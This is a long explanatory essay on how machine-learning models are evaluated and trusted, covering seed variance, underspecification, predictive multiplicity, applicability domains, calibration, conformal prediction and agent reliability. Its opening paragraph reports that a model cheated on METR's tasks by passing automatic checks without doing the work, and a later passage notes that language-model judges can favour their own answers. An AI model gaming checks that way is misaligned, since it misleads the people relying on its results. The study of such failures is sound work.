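Sometimes the testers have not settled what counts as a failure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at between 11 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and it did not regard the figures as robust. A model that cheats can pass the automatic check without doing the work that the check was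 meant to verify, and anyone who wants the work done should count that run as a failure.

Formatting can have a similar effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scoring program that looks for the model's answer on a particular line. In 70% of cases, one model trained to reason in Greek produced its reasoning but left out that line. After further training on the format, the figure fell to 26%. An accuracy score from such a test depends both on whether the model can solve the problem and on whether it writes the answer where the program looks.

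A language model's score can also change from run to run because the model usually picks its words partly at random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that changing the seed moved the benchmark scores of reasoning models considerably, especially on small test sets. With a lucky seed, a small model sometimes matched or beat a larger one.

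### Same data, same score, different model

Randomness also enters during training, which usually starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. A developer who trains twice with different seeds therefore gets two different models, and both may score equally well on the held-out test. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance, and they show that such models can behave very differently on other data. Statisticians had long known that many models can fit the same data, but D'Amour and colleagues connected this fact to failures in practical use.

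An epidemic model can fit early data well and still forecast the wrong peak. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is how many days they stay infectious. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, which is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but if nothing changes people's behaviour, infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first pair and under 5% with the second. The early data can't show which pair is right, so the forecast depends on the fitting program's starting values.

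Underspecification differs from a shortcut that improves accuracy on the training data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a model that relies on the ink will do well on such photographs. Every good model trained on them should learn to use the ink, so retraining on the same photographs won't help. With underspecification, some of the models that the training procedure could produce would work in the new setting, but the held-out test doesn't show which ones.

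To detect the problem, D'Amour and colleagues used a simple protocol:

1. Train the same model several times on the same data, changing only something arbitrary, usually the seed.
2. Check that the held-out scores are almost equal.
3. Run every model on stress tests. These may compare subgroups, use data that differ in a known way from the training data, or alter one detail of a case that ought not to affect the output.
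4. See whether the models differ more on the stress tests than on the held-out test, whether held-out scores predict the differences, and whether the differences are more than chance.

They applied this to ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs used to test image classifiers. They trained a standard model, ResNet-50, 50 times, and made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection. The stress tests used distorted copies of the ImageNet pictures, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and places. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between retrained models in brackets.

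| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which models would handle the distortion better. But the seed accounts for only a small part of the damage. Pixelation lowered accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, and most of the models ended up within a few points of one another. A developer who tested any one of them on pixelated pictures would therefore have found the large drop.

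The medical results are closer to real decisions. The team took a general image model and trained it further on retinal photographs to assess diabetic eye disease, repeating this ten times with different seeds. They tested the ten versions on four types of camera that appeared in the training data and on a fifth that did not. AUC varied more between versions on the new camera. The test set for that camera had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, so some extra variation was likely, but a statistical check made chance an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly the same calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with that camera could therefore get a different risk estimate for the same eye depending on the seed. This is a good reason for an intended use statement to name the camera, as IDx-DR's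 does.

Another case study used hospital records from 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The 15 models, of three designs with five random seeds each, had almost equal held-out scores. Staff normally measure creatinine, a sign of kidney function, in the morning, and take extra samples from patients they are worried about. A model can use the timing and choice of tests as a clue to what the staff think. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and differed more between models. Two models that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. The changes to the records were artificial, and kidney function does vary somewhat during the day, so the result suggests that performance could fall in hospitals with other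 routines but does not estimate the error rate there.

Models with nearly the same test score can also differ in how closely they follow unfair stereotypes. The team trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The team then measured how closely each version's treatment of "he" and "she" followed the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a similarly wide range, 0.31 to 0.55, between different kinds of model.

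A stress test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a supplier retrains the model, even on the same data, the buyer can't assume that the old result still holds. The protocol probably understates the problem, since developers make many arbitrary choices besides the seed.

### Later tests

These experiments date from 2020 and mostly used models that are small by current standards, but seeds still matter when developers fine-tune larger language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds. The model's scores varied more between seeds than with any change the researchers made to the data or training method, while the language and length of its reasoning hardly varied. Three runs are too few to measure the spread well, but they suggest that training can produce some behaviour consistently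 even when accuracy varies from run to run.

In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model at first seemed to improve with more training examples. Its error fell from 4.9% to 3.5%, and one of the drops between data sizes was statistically significant. The team then retrained the model with three new random seeds at each of four data sizes, and the average error was about 4% at every size. The original significance test had allowed for chance in the selection of test items, but not in the training.

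*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models on two standard collections of tasks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and found that overall scores and answers to individual questions varied widely between seeds.

When many models score equally well, a developer can often insist on one that behaves sensibly with little loss of performance, but somebody has to know which behaviour to insist on. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Doctors expect survival to fall, or at least not rise, as the cancer stage increases. Two types of model trained on the same data both broke this rule, in different ways. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which relationships should run in only one direction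 and built the answers into the training, and they report that this did not compromise performance. D'Amour and colleagues had similarly found that a kidney injury model trained without the time of day had the same held-out performance.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Underspecification also affects people within the population that the developer tested. Suppose two yes-or-no models are tested on the same 1,000 cases and each gets 50 wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so they disagree on no cases if they make identical mistakes and on 100 if their mistakes never overlap. Two models that are both 95% accurate could therefore give different answers to one person in ten.

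Models with similar accuracy can give different answers for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. Models from the same procedure tend to share many of their mistakes, which limits how often they disagree. The HALDETECT models were wrong about 40 times in 1,000. With yes-or-no answers, two such models could disagree on up to 80 cases if they shared no mistakes, but pairs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 16 to 32. Even 16 different answers per 1,000 people is a lot if the answer decides whether someone gets a benefit.

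The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons" as well as overall. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose disagreement as a way of doing so. A provider would train many models, keep those within a chosen margin ε of the best one's accuracy, and run all of them on the person's case. The conflict ratio is the share of models in the minority:

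c(x) = min(n₀, n₁) / (n₀ + n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of models that answer no and yes. If 130 models would reject an applicant and 70 would accept, the ratio is 0.35. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. The proposal is to send cases with a high ratio to a person.

The researchers tested the idea on artificial data in which the true answer for half of the cases was a coin flip. They trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 examples, changing only settings such as the random seed, and the models agreed far too often on the coin-flip cases. A set of only 200 models did much better when each was trained on its own random sample of the examples. Retraining with only new seeds can therefore miss much of the disagreement between models.

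In the same experiment, no model could be expected to be right on more than about 75% of new cases, yet the best one scored about 78% on the 2,000 test cases. Among thousands of models, a few will match the random outcomes in a particular test set by luck, so a developer who picks the top scorer should expect it to do worse in use.

On a simplified version of the COMPAS data, at least one of 500 small decision trees gave a different answer from the others for 48% of people. An exhaustive search found over 2 million such trees, but this raised the share only to 52%, so a modest number of models may be enough to find most of the conflicts, at least when the models are simple. One different answer among 500 is a weak reason for doubt, so Frohnapfel and colleagues also count the people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

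The result depends heavily on which models count as comparable. The artificial experiment and another on employment data both included models whose accuracy was within 10 percentage points (ε) of the best model's. The best employment model was right 77.6% of the time, so models that were right only 67.6% of the time were included. Some of the conflict may therefore come from worse models, and an applicant could fairly reply that nobody would have used them.

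A high conflict ratio is a reason to look again at a case, but a low one doesn't show that the answer is right. If a shortcut such as the chest drain works on the training data, all the models may miss the same untreated patient. If the label is a poor proxy, they may all predict the same label and be wrong about what it stands for. The ratio measures how much the answer depends on the choice of model, so finding the error rate still requires comparing answers with the truth.

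### Do better scores carry over to new conditions?

A held-out score is still some evidence of how a model will do on other data. D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models with more training data improved on a wide range of stress tests, and these gains closely matched their gains on held-out tests. In their own results, BiT beat ResNet-50 by about 10 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and also did better on every stress test in the table. Someone choosing between two very different models would usually be right to prefer the one with the higher held-out score.

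Among models with nearly equal test scores, the score is a weaker guide to how they will rank on new data. In one study, 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure had similar accuracy on British participants. The rank correlation between their accuracy on that group and on people classed as non-British was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both groups. The relationship also varies with the kind of new data. Among 100 language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, held-out accuracy had a correlation of 0.40 with accuracy on misspelled text and 0.05 with accuracy on a test that used antonyms.

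A model can score higher on a test and work less well in practice when its training data contain a shortcut. For example, if doctors marked suspicious skin lesions with ink before the lesions were photographed, a model that relies on the ink will do better on the held-out photographs and worse on patients whom no doctor has examined yet.

Even when the two kinds of accuracy rise together, a buyer can tell which model is likely to be better, but not how often that model will be wrong. BiT classified 86.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, and 52.0% of ObjectNet's. The figures are not strictly comparable, because ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's categories. Still, nobody could have worked out the 52.0% without collecting photographs of objects in unusual places and running the model on them.

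## How a system can judge whether to trust a single output

A benefits office that has tested its letter-reading model knows how often the model is wrong on average, but not whether it is right about a particular letter. Several methods give each new case a score that helps indicate whether the output is right. If the score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off, the system leaves the case to a person. Some methods only compare the input with the training data. Others use the model's own output, the outputs of several models, or a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes.

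### Distance from the training data

Under the OECD's principles, a model should have an applicability domain, so chemists routinely check how closely a new molecule resembles those in the training data. A program uses the molecules' properties or structural features to calculate how far the new molecule is from the training molecules, and any molecule beyond a cut-off counts as outside the domain.

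*SbD4Skin by EosCloud* presents a tool for predicting skin irritation and related effects, which uses one of the simplest methods for calculating a model's valid domain. The tool averages the training molecules' properties to find a central point, and the domain extends from there as far as the most distant training molecule. A single unusual molecule in the training data can therefore greatly enlarge the domain, and much of the space inside it may contain no data.

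*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how dense the training data are around each new case. The program rescales the properties so that they vary by similar amounts, then places hills over the training cases, much as Christensen and colleagues did for collision avoidance. A case in an empty region gets a low density even if training cases surround it. Schultz and colleagues found that low density generally went with larger errors and less reliable error bars. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applied the same method to another materials problem and found the same pattern.

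The software library in *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) offers 11 such calculations, and *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* notes that no single method is universally accepted. The review covers models that predict whether chemicals disrupt thyroid hormones, and about 37% of them had no explicit domain.

The choice of cut-off can matter as much as the choice of calculation. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 for 18,992 candidate molecules that a model rated as almost certain to have a smell. A cut-off of about 0.25, which came from the training data, placed 93.0% of the candidates inside the domain. Raising the cut-off for the same model and molecules reduced that share to 68.5% at 0.35 and 55.7% at 0.40.

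Distance from the training data gives some indication of average performance. *ToxLens* (2026) sorted test molecules into four equal groups by their similarity to the closest training molecule. The average AUC over a set of toxicity tests was 0.86 in the most similar group and 0.77 in the most distant. For one test, of binding to an oestrogen receptor, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.71 between these groups, while for another it hardly varied. *ToxLens* warns against treating the overall pattern as a rule for each molecule.

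In a larger comparison, distance did worse than the model's own confidence. Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, tested both kinds of measure on ten collections of molecules and six types of classifier. They ranked the predictions by each measure, from the most reliable for one class to the most reliable for the other, with the doubtful ones in between, and calculated the AUC of each ranking. In the average rankings, no distance measure beat a confidence measure for any classifier. One classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its own probabilities ranked the predictions significantly better than chance on all ten collections, while the best distance measure did so on five.

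Klingspohn and colleagues explain this by noting that an isolated molecule may lie near the boundary between toxic and harmless, where a slightly misplaced boundary changes the answer, or far out on the toxic side, where any reasonable boundary gives the right answer. A distance measure can't distinguish these cases because it uses neither the training labels nor the model's answer.

However, the comparison put distance measures at some disadvantage. The team split most of the collections at random, so the test molecules came from the same source as the training molecules. Few can have been of a truly new kind, which left little for a check for unfamiliar cases to detect.

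### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Machine-learning researchers call the same task out-of-distribution detection. An input is out of distribution if it does not come from the source that produced the training data. A detector for images might measure simple properties such as brightness. It might also use a network that compresses and rebuilds familiar pictures, and flag any picture the network rebuilds badly. Dario and colleagues distinguish changes in form, such as new lighting, from changes in content, such as a new kind of object, and consider changes in content harder to detect.

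A team that trains a detector for unfamiliar inputs has plenty of familiar inputs but no representative sample of unfamiliar ones. Suppose the team has chest X-rays of adults. The detector will need to react to bone size if the hospital starts to X-ray children, and to contrast if the hospital buys a new machine. The team can't tell from the adult X-rays which feature will matter. It can add X-rays of children and X-rays from other machines to the training data, but it can't do this for changes that nobody has thought of.

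Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that in some broad settings no training procedure can reliably learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar sources sometimes produce identical inputs, which a detector can't tell apart. They also found narrower conditions under which learning is possible, so the result does not rule out useful detectors for particular jobs.

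Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject some correct outputs and miss some errors. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to their runway pictures. At the strongest level, the runway detector was still right on 71% of the pictures, but the limits on image properties rejected about 95% of them. The ordinary test images showed that a model can also make many mistakes on the kind of inputs it was trained on. A user needs to know the set of inputs on which the model is correct, which Dario and colleagues call the model's scope. Finding the exact scope would require knowing the right answer for every possible input.

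### Confidence and disagreement

Most classifiers already produce a number that looks like a measure of trust. A typical neural network calculates a raw score zᵢ for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the top answer a probability of 94%, and doubling all the scores raises it to 99.7%. In a simple linear model, raw scores grow as a case moves away from the boundary between answers, even if no training case lies in that direction. The top answer for a very unusual case can therefore get a very high probability. The probabilities must also add up to 100%, so the model divides all of the probability among the known classes even when a picture shows none of them.

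Developers can correct overconfident probabilities by comparing them with the outcomes of held-out cases, but the correction applies only to similar cases. Suppose a fraud model is well calibrated in an office where half of the claims are fraudulent. A score of 80% there means the odds of fraud are 4 to 1. The agency then uses the model in an office where 10% of claims are fraudulent. The odds before looking at a claim are now 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so, if nothing else differs, the same score means odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. The score now greatly overstates the chance of fraud, but the office could still use it to decide which claims to check first, because the order of the claims hasn't changed.

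Calibration can also worsen when the inputs change. In *ToxLens*, the average gap between stated confidence and observed results was 8 percentage points for the molecules most similar to the training data and 13 points for the least similar, for which users most need accurate probabilities.

The model's internal values can also mislead on disturbed inputs. Dario and colleagues recorded these values on training images that the runway detector handled correctly, drew boxes around the values, and rejected any image whose values fell outside the boxes. Used alone on ordinary test images, this check rejected 20% of the images that the detector got wrong and 8% of those it got right. On the images with the heaviest speckle, it did worse than random rejection, rejecting only 6% of the images the detector got wrong and 46% of those it got right.

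Another approach is to measure how much a group of models, called an ensemble, disagrees about a case. The conflict ratio does this for yes-or-no answers by counting votes. For numerical outputs, the standard deviation of the models' predictions can be used instead. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, compared this standard deviation with distance measures and other methods on five public datasets, including house prices and wine quality. The drug company GSK, which uses models to predict vaccine yields, sponsored the work. The researchers ranked the test cases by each measure and counted how many a user could accept before the average error passed a set limit. With the ensemble's standard deviation, a user could accept about 62% of cases on average, against 48% with the best distance measure.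 But on Californian house prices, that distance measure did better, at 68% against 48%.

Klingspohn and colleagues found that disagreement did slightly worse than the class probabilities. The kind of prediction may explain the difference. A classifier's probability already reflects how close the case is to the boundary, whereas an ordinary model that predicts a price gives no indication of its uncertainty, so disagreement adds more there. As with the conflict ratio, disagreement can't reveal mistakes that all the models share in either setting.

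### Declining the least confident cases

Selective prediction allows a model to give no prediction for some cases. To judge the result, a user needs to know the share of cases that receive a prediction and the error rate on those cases.

Suppose the benefits office runs its model on 10,000 letters and gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. It then ranks the letters by the model's confidence and declines the 2,000 lowest-ranked. If these contain 400 of the errors, the other 8,000 contain 100, so the error rate on the accepted letters is 1.25%, at an acceptance rate of 80%. Declining 2,000 letters at random would have left the error rate at about 5%, so the improvement is due entirely to the ranking. The drawback is that caseworkers now have to read 1,600 letters that the model had got right.

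An error rate on accepted cases means little without the acceptance rate. *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition* predicts how molecules interact with proteins that pump substances out of cells. It treats predictions with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 as outside the model's domain and excludes them when measuring performance. This is a sensible use of confidence, but almost any model will look better without its least certain predictions. A buyer who expects an answer for every molecule needs to know how many were excluded.

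The 1.25% is still an average, so the office would have to measure the rate separately for Spanish letters and any other group it is worried about. It should also choose the cut-off on one set of letters and measure the results on another, since a cut-off chosen to work well on one set will usually do worse on new letters.

After a distribution shift, the same cut-off can produce different acceptance and error rates. If the model becomes less confident on the new cases, the system will decline more of them and the caseworkers will notice the extra work. If the model is confidently wrong, the acceptance rate may not change.

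### A list of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee for a list of possible answers instead of a single one. It can be added to any trained model. For a model that chooses between ten skin conditions, with a target of 90%, a common version works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
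2. Give each case a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the true condition.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every condition with a score of 0.85 or less, which here means every condition that the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

The cut-off is the 90th score because the new patient brings the total to 100 cases, and 90% of 100 is 90. In general, with n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

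The guarantee requires the 100 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Cases drawn independently from the same source meet this condition. The new patient's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list contains the true condition. Conformal coverage, the share of cases in which the list contains the true answer, is therefore at least 90% on average.

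The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a worse model produces longer lists. A list of seven skin conditions may satisfy the guarantee without helping the doctor much. Klingspohn and colleagues point out that a better confidence measure makes the method more efficient, which in practice means shorter lists. The guarantee no longer holds if the new patients come from a different source, such as a clinic with another camera, because their scores are then no longer equally likely to fall at each place in the ranking.

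The 90% is also an average over all the sets of calibration cases the developer might have drawn. With one particular set of 99, the conformal coverage for future patients could be somewhat higher or lower. If the cases are independent and no scores tie, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and about 1 point with 999. Vladimir Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) shows that this version of the method limits such variation without modification.

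### Why there is no guarantee for each patient

The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients, though a patient may take it to mean a 90% chance for someone like them. If the list is always right for 90% of patients and always wrong for the other 10%, conformal coverage is still exactly 90%. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients, such as those with dark skin or a rare disease, could therefore get a wrong list every time.

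The stronger guarantee that patients want would require

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 90% for every x

where x stands for everything the model receives about a patient, Y is the true answer and C(X) is the list. Several researchers, starting with Vovk and with Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can promise this without assumptions about the population. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the gap as one between knowing that predictions are valid on average and knowing that they are valid for a given individual.

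The difficulty comes from inputs that vary continuously. If records contain enough precise measurements, no calibration case exactly matches the new patient. There could always be a population identical to the real one except in a tiny region around this patient, where the outcomes are completely different. A sample would almost never include anyone from that region, so the data can't rule out such a population. A method that guarantees a 90% chance of including the right answer for every patient in every possible population has to allow for this one, so it can't safely exclude any answer. It could meet the guarantee by listing every possible answer for a random 90% of patients and none for the rest, but that would be useless in practice.

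*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) recounts this result for continuous features, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a new derivation, so later work has not overcome it. However, *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review, notes that exact guarantees are possible if the developer knows or assumes the distribution that produces the data, or if the same input recurs with some positive probability. For example, a model that uses three yes-or-no questions has only eight possible inputs, so a developer could collect enough examples of each.

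Developers can also offer a weaker guarantee that covers only groups they name in advance. They calculate a separate cut-off for each group, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. With 99 calibration cases for each of five age groups, the lists would contain the true answer at least 90% of the time, on average, in every group. But this takes 495 cases instead of 99, and a 90% target needs at least nine cases per group. With eight, the cut-off would have to be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. For groups with fewer than nine cases, the method has to list every possible answer.

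Developers can also group cases by their true answer. A developer might calculate one cut-off from patients with melanoma and another from those with harmless moles, so that good results on the many harmless moles can't make up for missed melanomas. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists both kinds of group among the ways to partly get around the impossibility result. It also describes a more flexible condition that requires errors to balance out when weighted by chosen functions of the input. These functions can represent overlapping groups.

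A developer who can't name the groups could try to protect every group above a certain size. Suppose the aim is 90% conformal coverage for any group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. An overall target of 99% achieves this, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would affect at most 1% / 10% = 10% of it. Barber and colleagues show that without further assumptions, no method can do much better than this crude solution, which tends to produce long lists. A hidden group smaller than a tenth would still have no protection.

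### Models that predict another model's success

A separate model can learn from past successes and failures to predict whether a system will succeed on a new case. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, describe such models, called assessors, with the formula

R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r)

Here π is a description of the system, μ is the case and r is a possible score. The assessor estimates how likely each score is. A developer trains an assessor by collecting test results from one or more systems, describing each case by features such as length or topic, and fitting an ordinary prediction model to the scores.

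An assessor also has a valid domain. Tešić and colleagues warn that even in a simple assessor, the weights on the features depend on the mix of tasks in the test data. They studied a contest in which teams of AI agents played games meant to reward cooperation. The winning entry used fixed strategies written for particular games, and the top entries tended to do well where cooperation wasn't needed. An assessor trained on these results could predict high scores for such an entry in similar games but be wrong about games that require cooperation.

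One approach estimates a system's abilities and compares them with the demands of each task. The further ability exceeds demand, the more likely the system is to succeed. Researchers report that this approach predicts success accurately, and it also gives users some idea of why a system fails. It depends on people describing each task's demands correctly, and the researchers recommend improving those descriptions.

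Long answers from language models are harder to judge because they can be partly right. A confidence of 80% in a summary might mean an 80% chance that all of it is correct, or certainty that 80% of it is. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, therefore predict a quality score for each answer, with a 95% interval. They used 11 datasets covering tasks such as summarization, translation and writing computer code, with answers from the language model Llama 3.2. One of their methods prompts the model for a confidence rating, or has it answer several times and measures how well the answers agree. It then fits a standard statistical model to predict the score from these signals. They report that this worked well across tasks with as few as 16 scored examples.

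They also gave a language model the question, the answer and some scored examples, and asked it to predict the score. The results were inconsistent. Earlier studies they cite found that such judges can favour their own answers and misjudge questions they cannot solve.

The result with 16 examples is encouraging for an office that can't mark thousands of answers, but the predicted scores mostly measure how closely an answer matches a reference answer. To learn whether a summary left out a claimant's illness, the office would need examples marked for that. Sixteen examples may be enough to fit the predictor, but they are far too few to show how often its 95% intervals miss the actual score. Hsu and colleagues make their predictions after the model has answered. Predicting success from the question alone would let the office avoid generating a bad answer, but they note that this is harder.

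### Confidence and consistency in agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. They attempted each task five times and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing.

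The researchers measured consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off random word choice wherever the model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also lowered the success rate of many models. Whether a customer gets a refund could therefore depend on how the request is worded, or vary from one run to the next.

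Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's models did particularly well. The ability to tell successes from failures had generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it had not improved much and was worse in some of the newest models. Calibration can improve when this ability doesn't, because calibration alone doesn't identify the failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify which tasks to check. Selective prediction with this agent would work no better than declining tasks at random.

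Errors in the benchmark also affected the results. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that correctly solves the task and reports high confidence looks overconfident. The agents' calibration looked better once Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty tasks. Only 26 tasks remained, and the team used a single software set-up for each benchmark, so a developer with a different set-up or a newer model might get different results. Still, an agent's confidence ratings need to be tested on the tasks at hand, as does any account it gives of how it reached an answer.

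### Who takes the declined cases

Declining a case helps only if someone or something else handles it better. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes systems that respond to low confidence by looking up more information, switching to another model or passing the case to a person. In the benefits office, caseworkers handle the 2,000 declined letters, which takes 500 hours at 15 minutes each.

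The office might assume that its caseworkers are wrong as often on these letters as on any others. But some cases are hard for everyone. Klingspohn and colleagues note that cases near a classifier's boundary are often those where the recorded labels are unreliable or the available information can't separate the classes. A person who receives only the same information may do no better than the model. The model's 100 remaining errors stay in the total, so the overall result depends on how often the caseworkers are wrong on the declined letters:

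| Caseworkers' error rate on declined letters | Errors on declined letters | Errors on all 10,000 letters | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 200 | 2% |
| 15% | 300 | 400 | 4% |
| 20% | 400 | 500 | 5% |
| 30% | 600 | 700 | 7% |

At 20%, the office has paid for 500 hours of work and has as many errors as the model made alone, and at 30% it has more errors.

How hard a declined case is for a person depends on why the system declined it. A letter in an unfamiliar layout may be very different from the training data but easy for a person to read. A letter that hints at a new illness without naming it may be just as ambiguous to a caseworker, though the caseworker can telephone the claimant. A pilot who takes over when a runway detector rejects an image has only seconds to act, and fog that obscures the camera's view may also obscure the pilot's.

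Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may still be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect. This depends on the reviewer catching the failures. The office could find out which row of the table applies by having caseworkers decide a sample of declined letters without seeing the model's answer, then checking their decisions against the claimants' full medical records.

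## What explanations of an output say about its validity

A caseworker who sees the letter-reading model's answer may also want to know the reasons for it. The office could highlight the words that most affected the result, or ask a language model to explain its answer. These are post hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output produced afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself. Such an explanation can misdescribe the model, and even an accurate description of the model doesn't show that its answer is correct, though people often take a sensible explanation as a sign that it is.

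### How a feature attribution works

The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. A widely used method called SHAP calculates these numbers as Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a group's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of rearrest from two facts about a person:

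| | No previous arrest | Previous arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or over | 10% | 30% |
| Under 25 | 20% | 80% |

The person to be explained is under 25, has a previous arrest and gets a prediction of 80%. If a quarter of the comparison population falls in each cell, the average prediction is 35%, so the explanation has to account for the other 45 points. The method adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and records how the average prediction changes:

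- Age first: the average for people under 25 is 50%, so age adds 15 points. The arrest then adds 30.
- Arrest first: the average for people with a previous arrest is 55%, so the arrest adds 20 points. Age then adds 25.

Averaging the two orders gives age (15 + 25) / 2 = 20 points and the arrest (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 points, which add up to 45. In symbols, where v is the average prediction once the listed facts are known, the value for feature 1 is

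φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

The result depends on the comparison population, just as a COMPAS score depends on the norm group. If everyone in the comparison population had a previous arrest and half were under 25, the average prediction would be 55%. Age would then get 25 points and the arrest none, even though the model and the person would be the same.

Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. A model with 37 features has about 137 billion combinations, so a version called KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of them. Another method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them and fits a simple equation to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. For images, a saliency map colours each pixel by its importance, for instance by how much a small change in that pixel would alter the output.

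None of these calculations uses the true outcome. If police rearrest 40% of young people with a previous arrest, the model's prediction is twice the true rate, but the Shapley values are still 20 and 25. Mukundan and colleagues similarly point out that an attribution can identify the features that lowered a job applicant's score without showing that those features indicate a lack of integrity.

### Checking an explanation against the model

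An explanation should at least depend on the model it describes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps do. To erase what trained image networks had learned, they replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a bird might be labelled "truck". They trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

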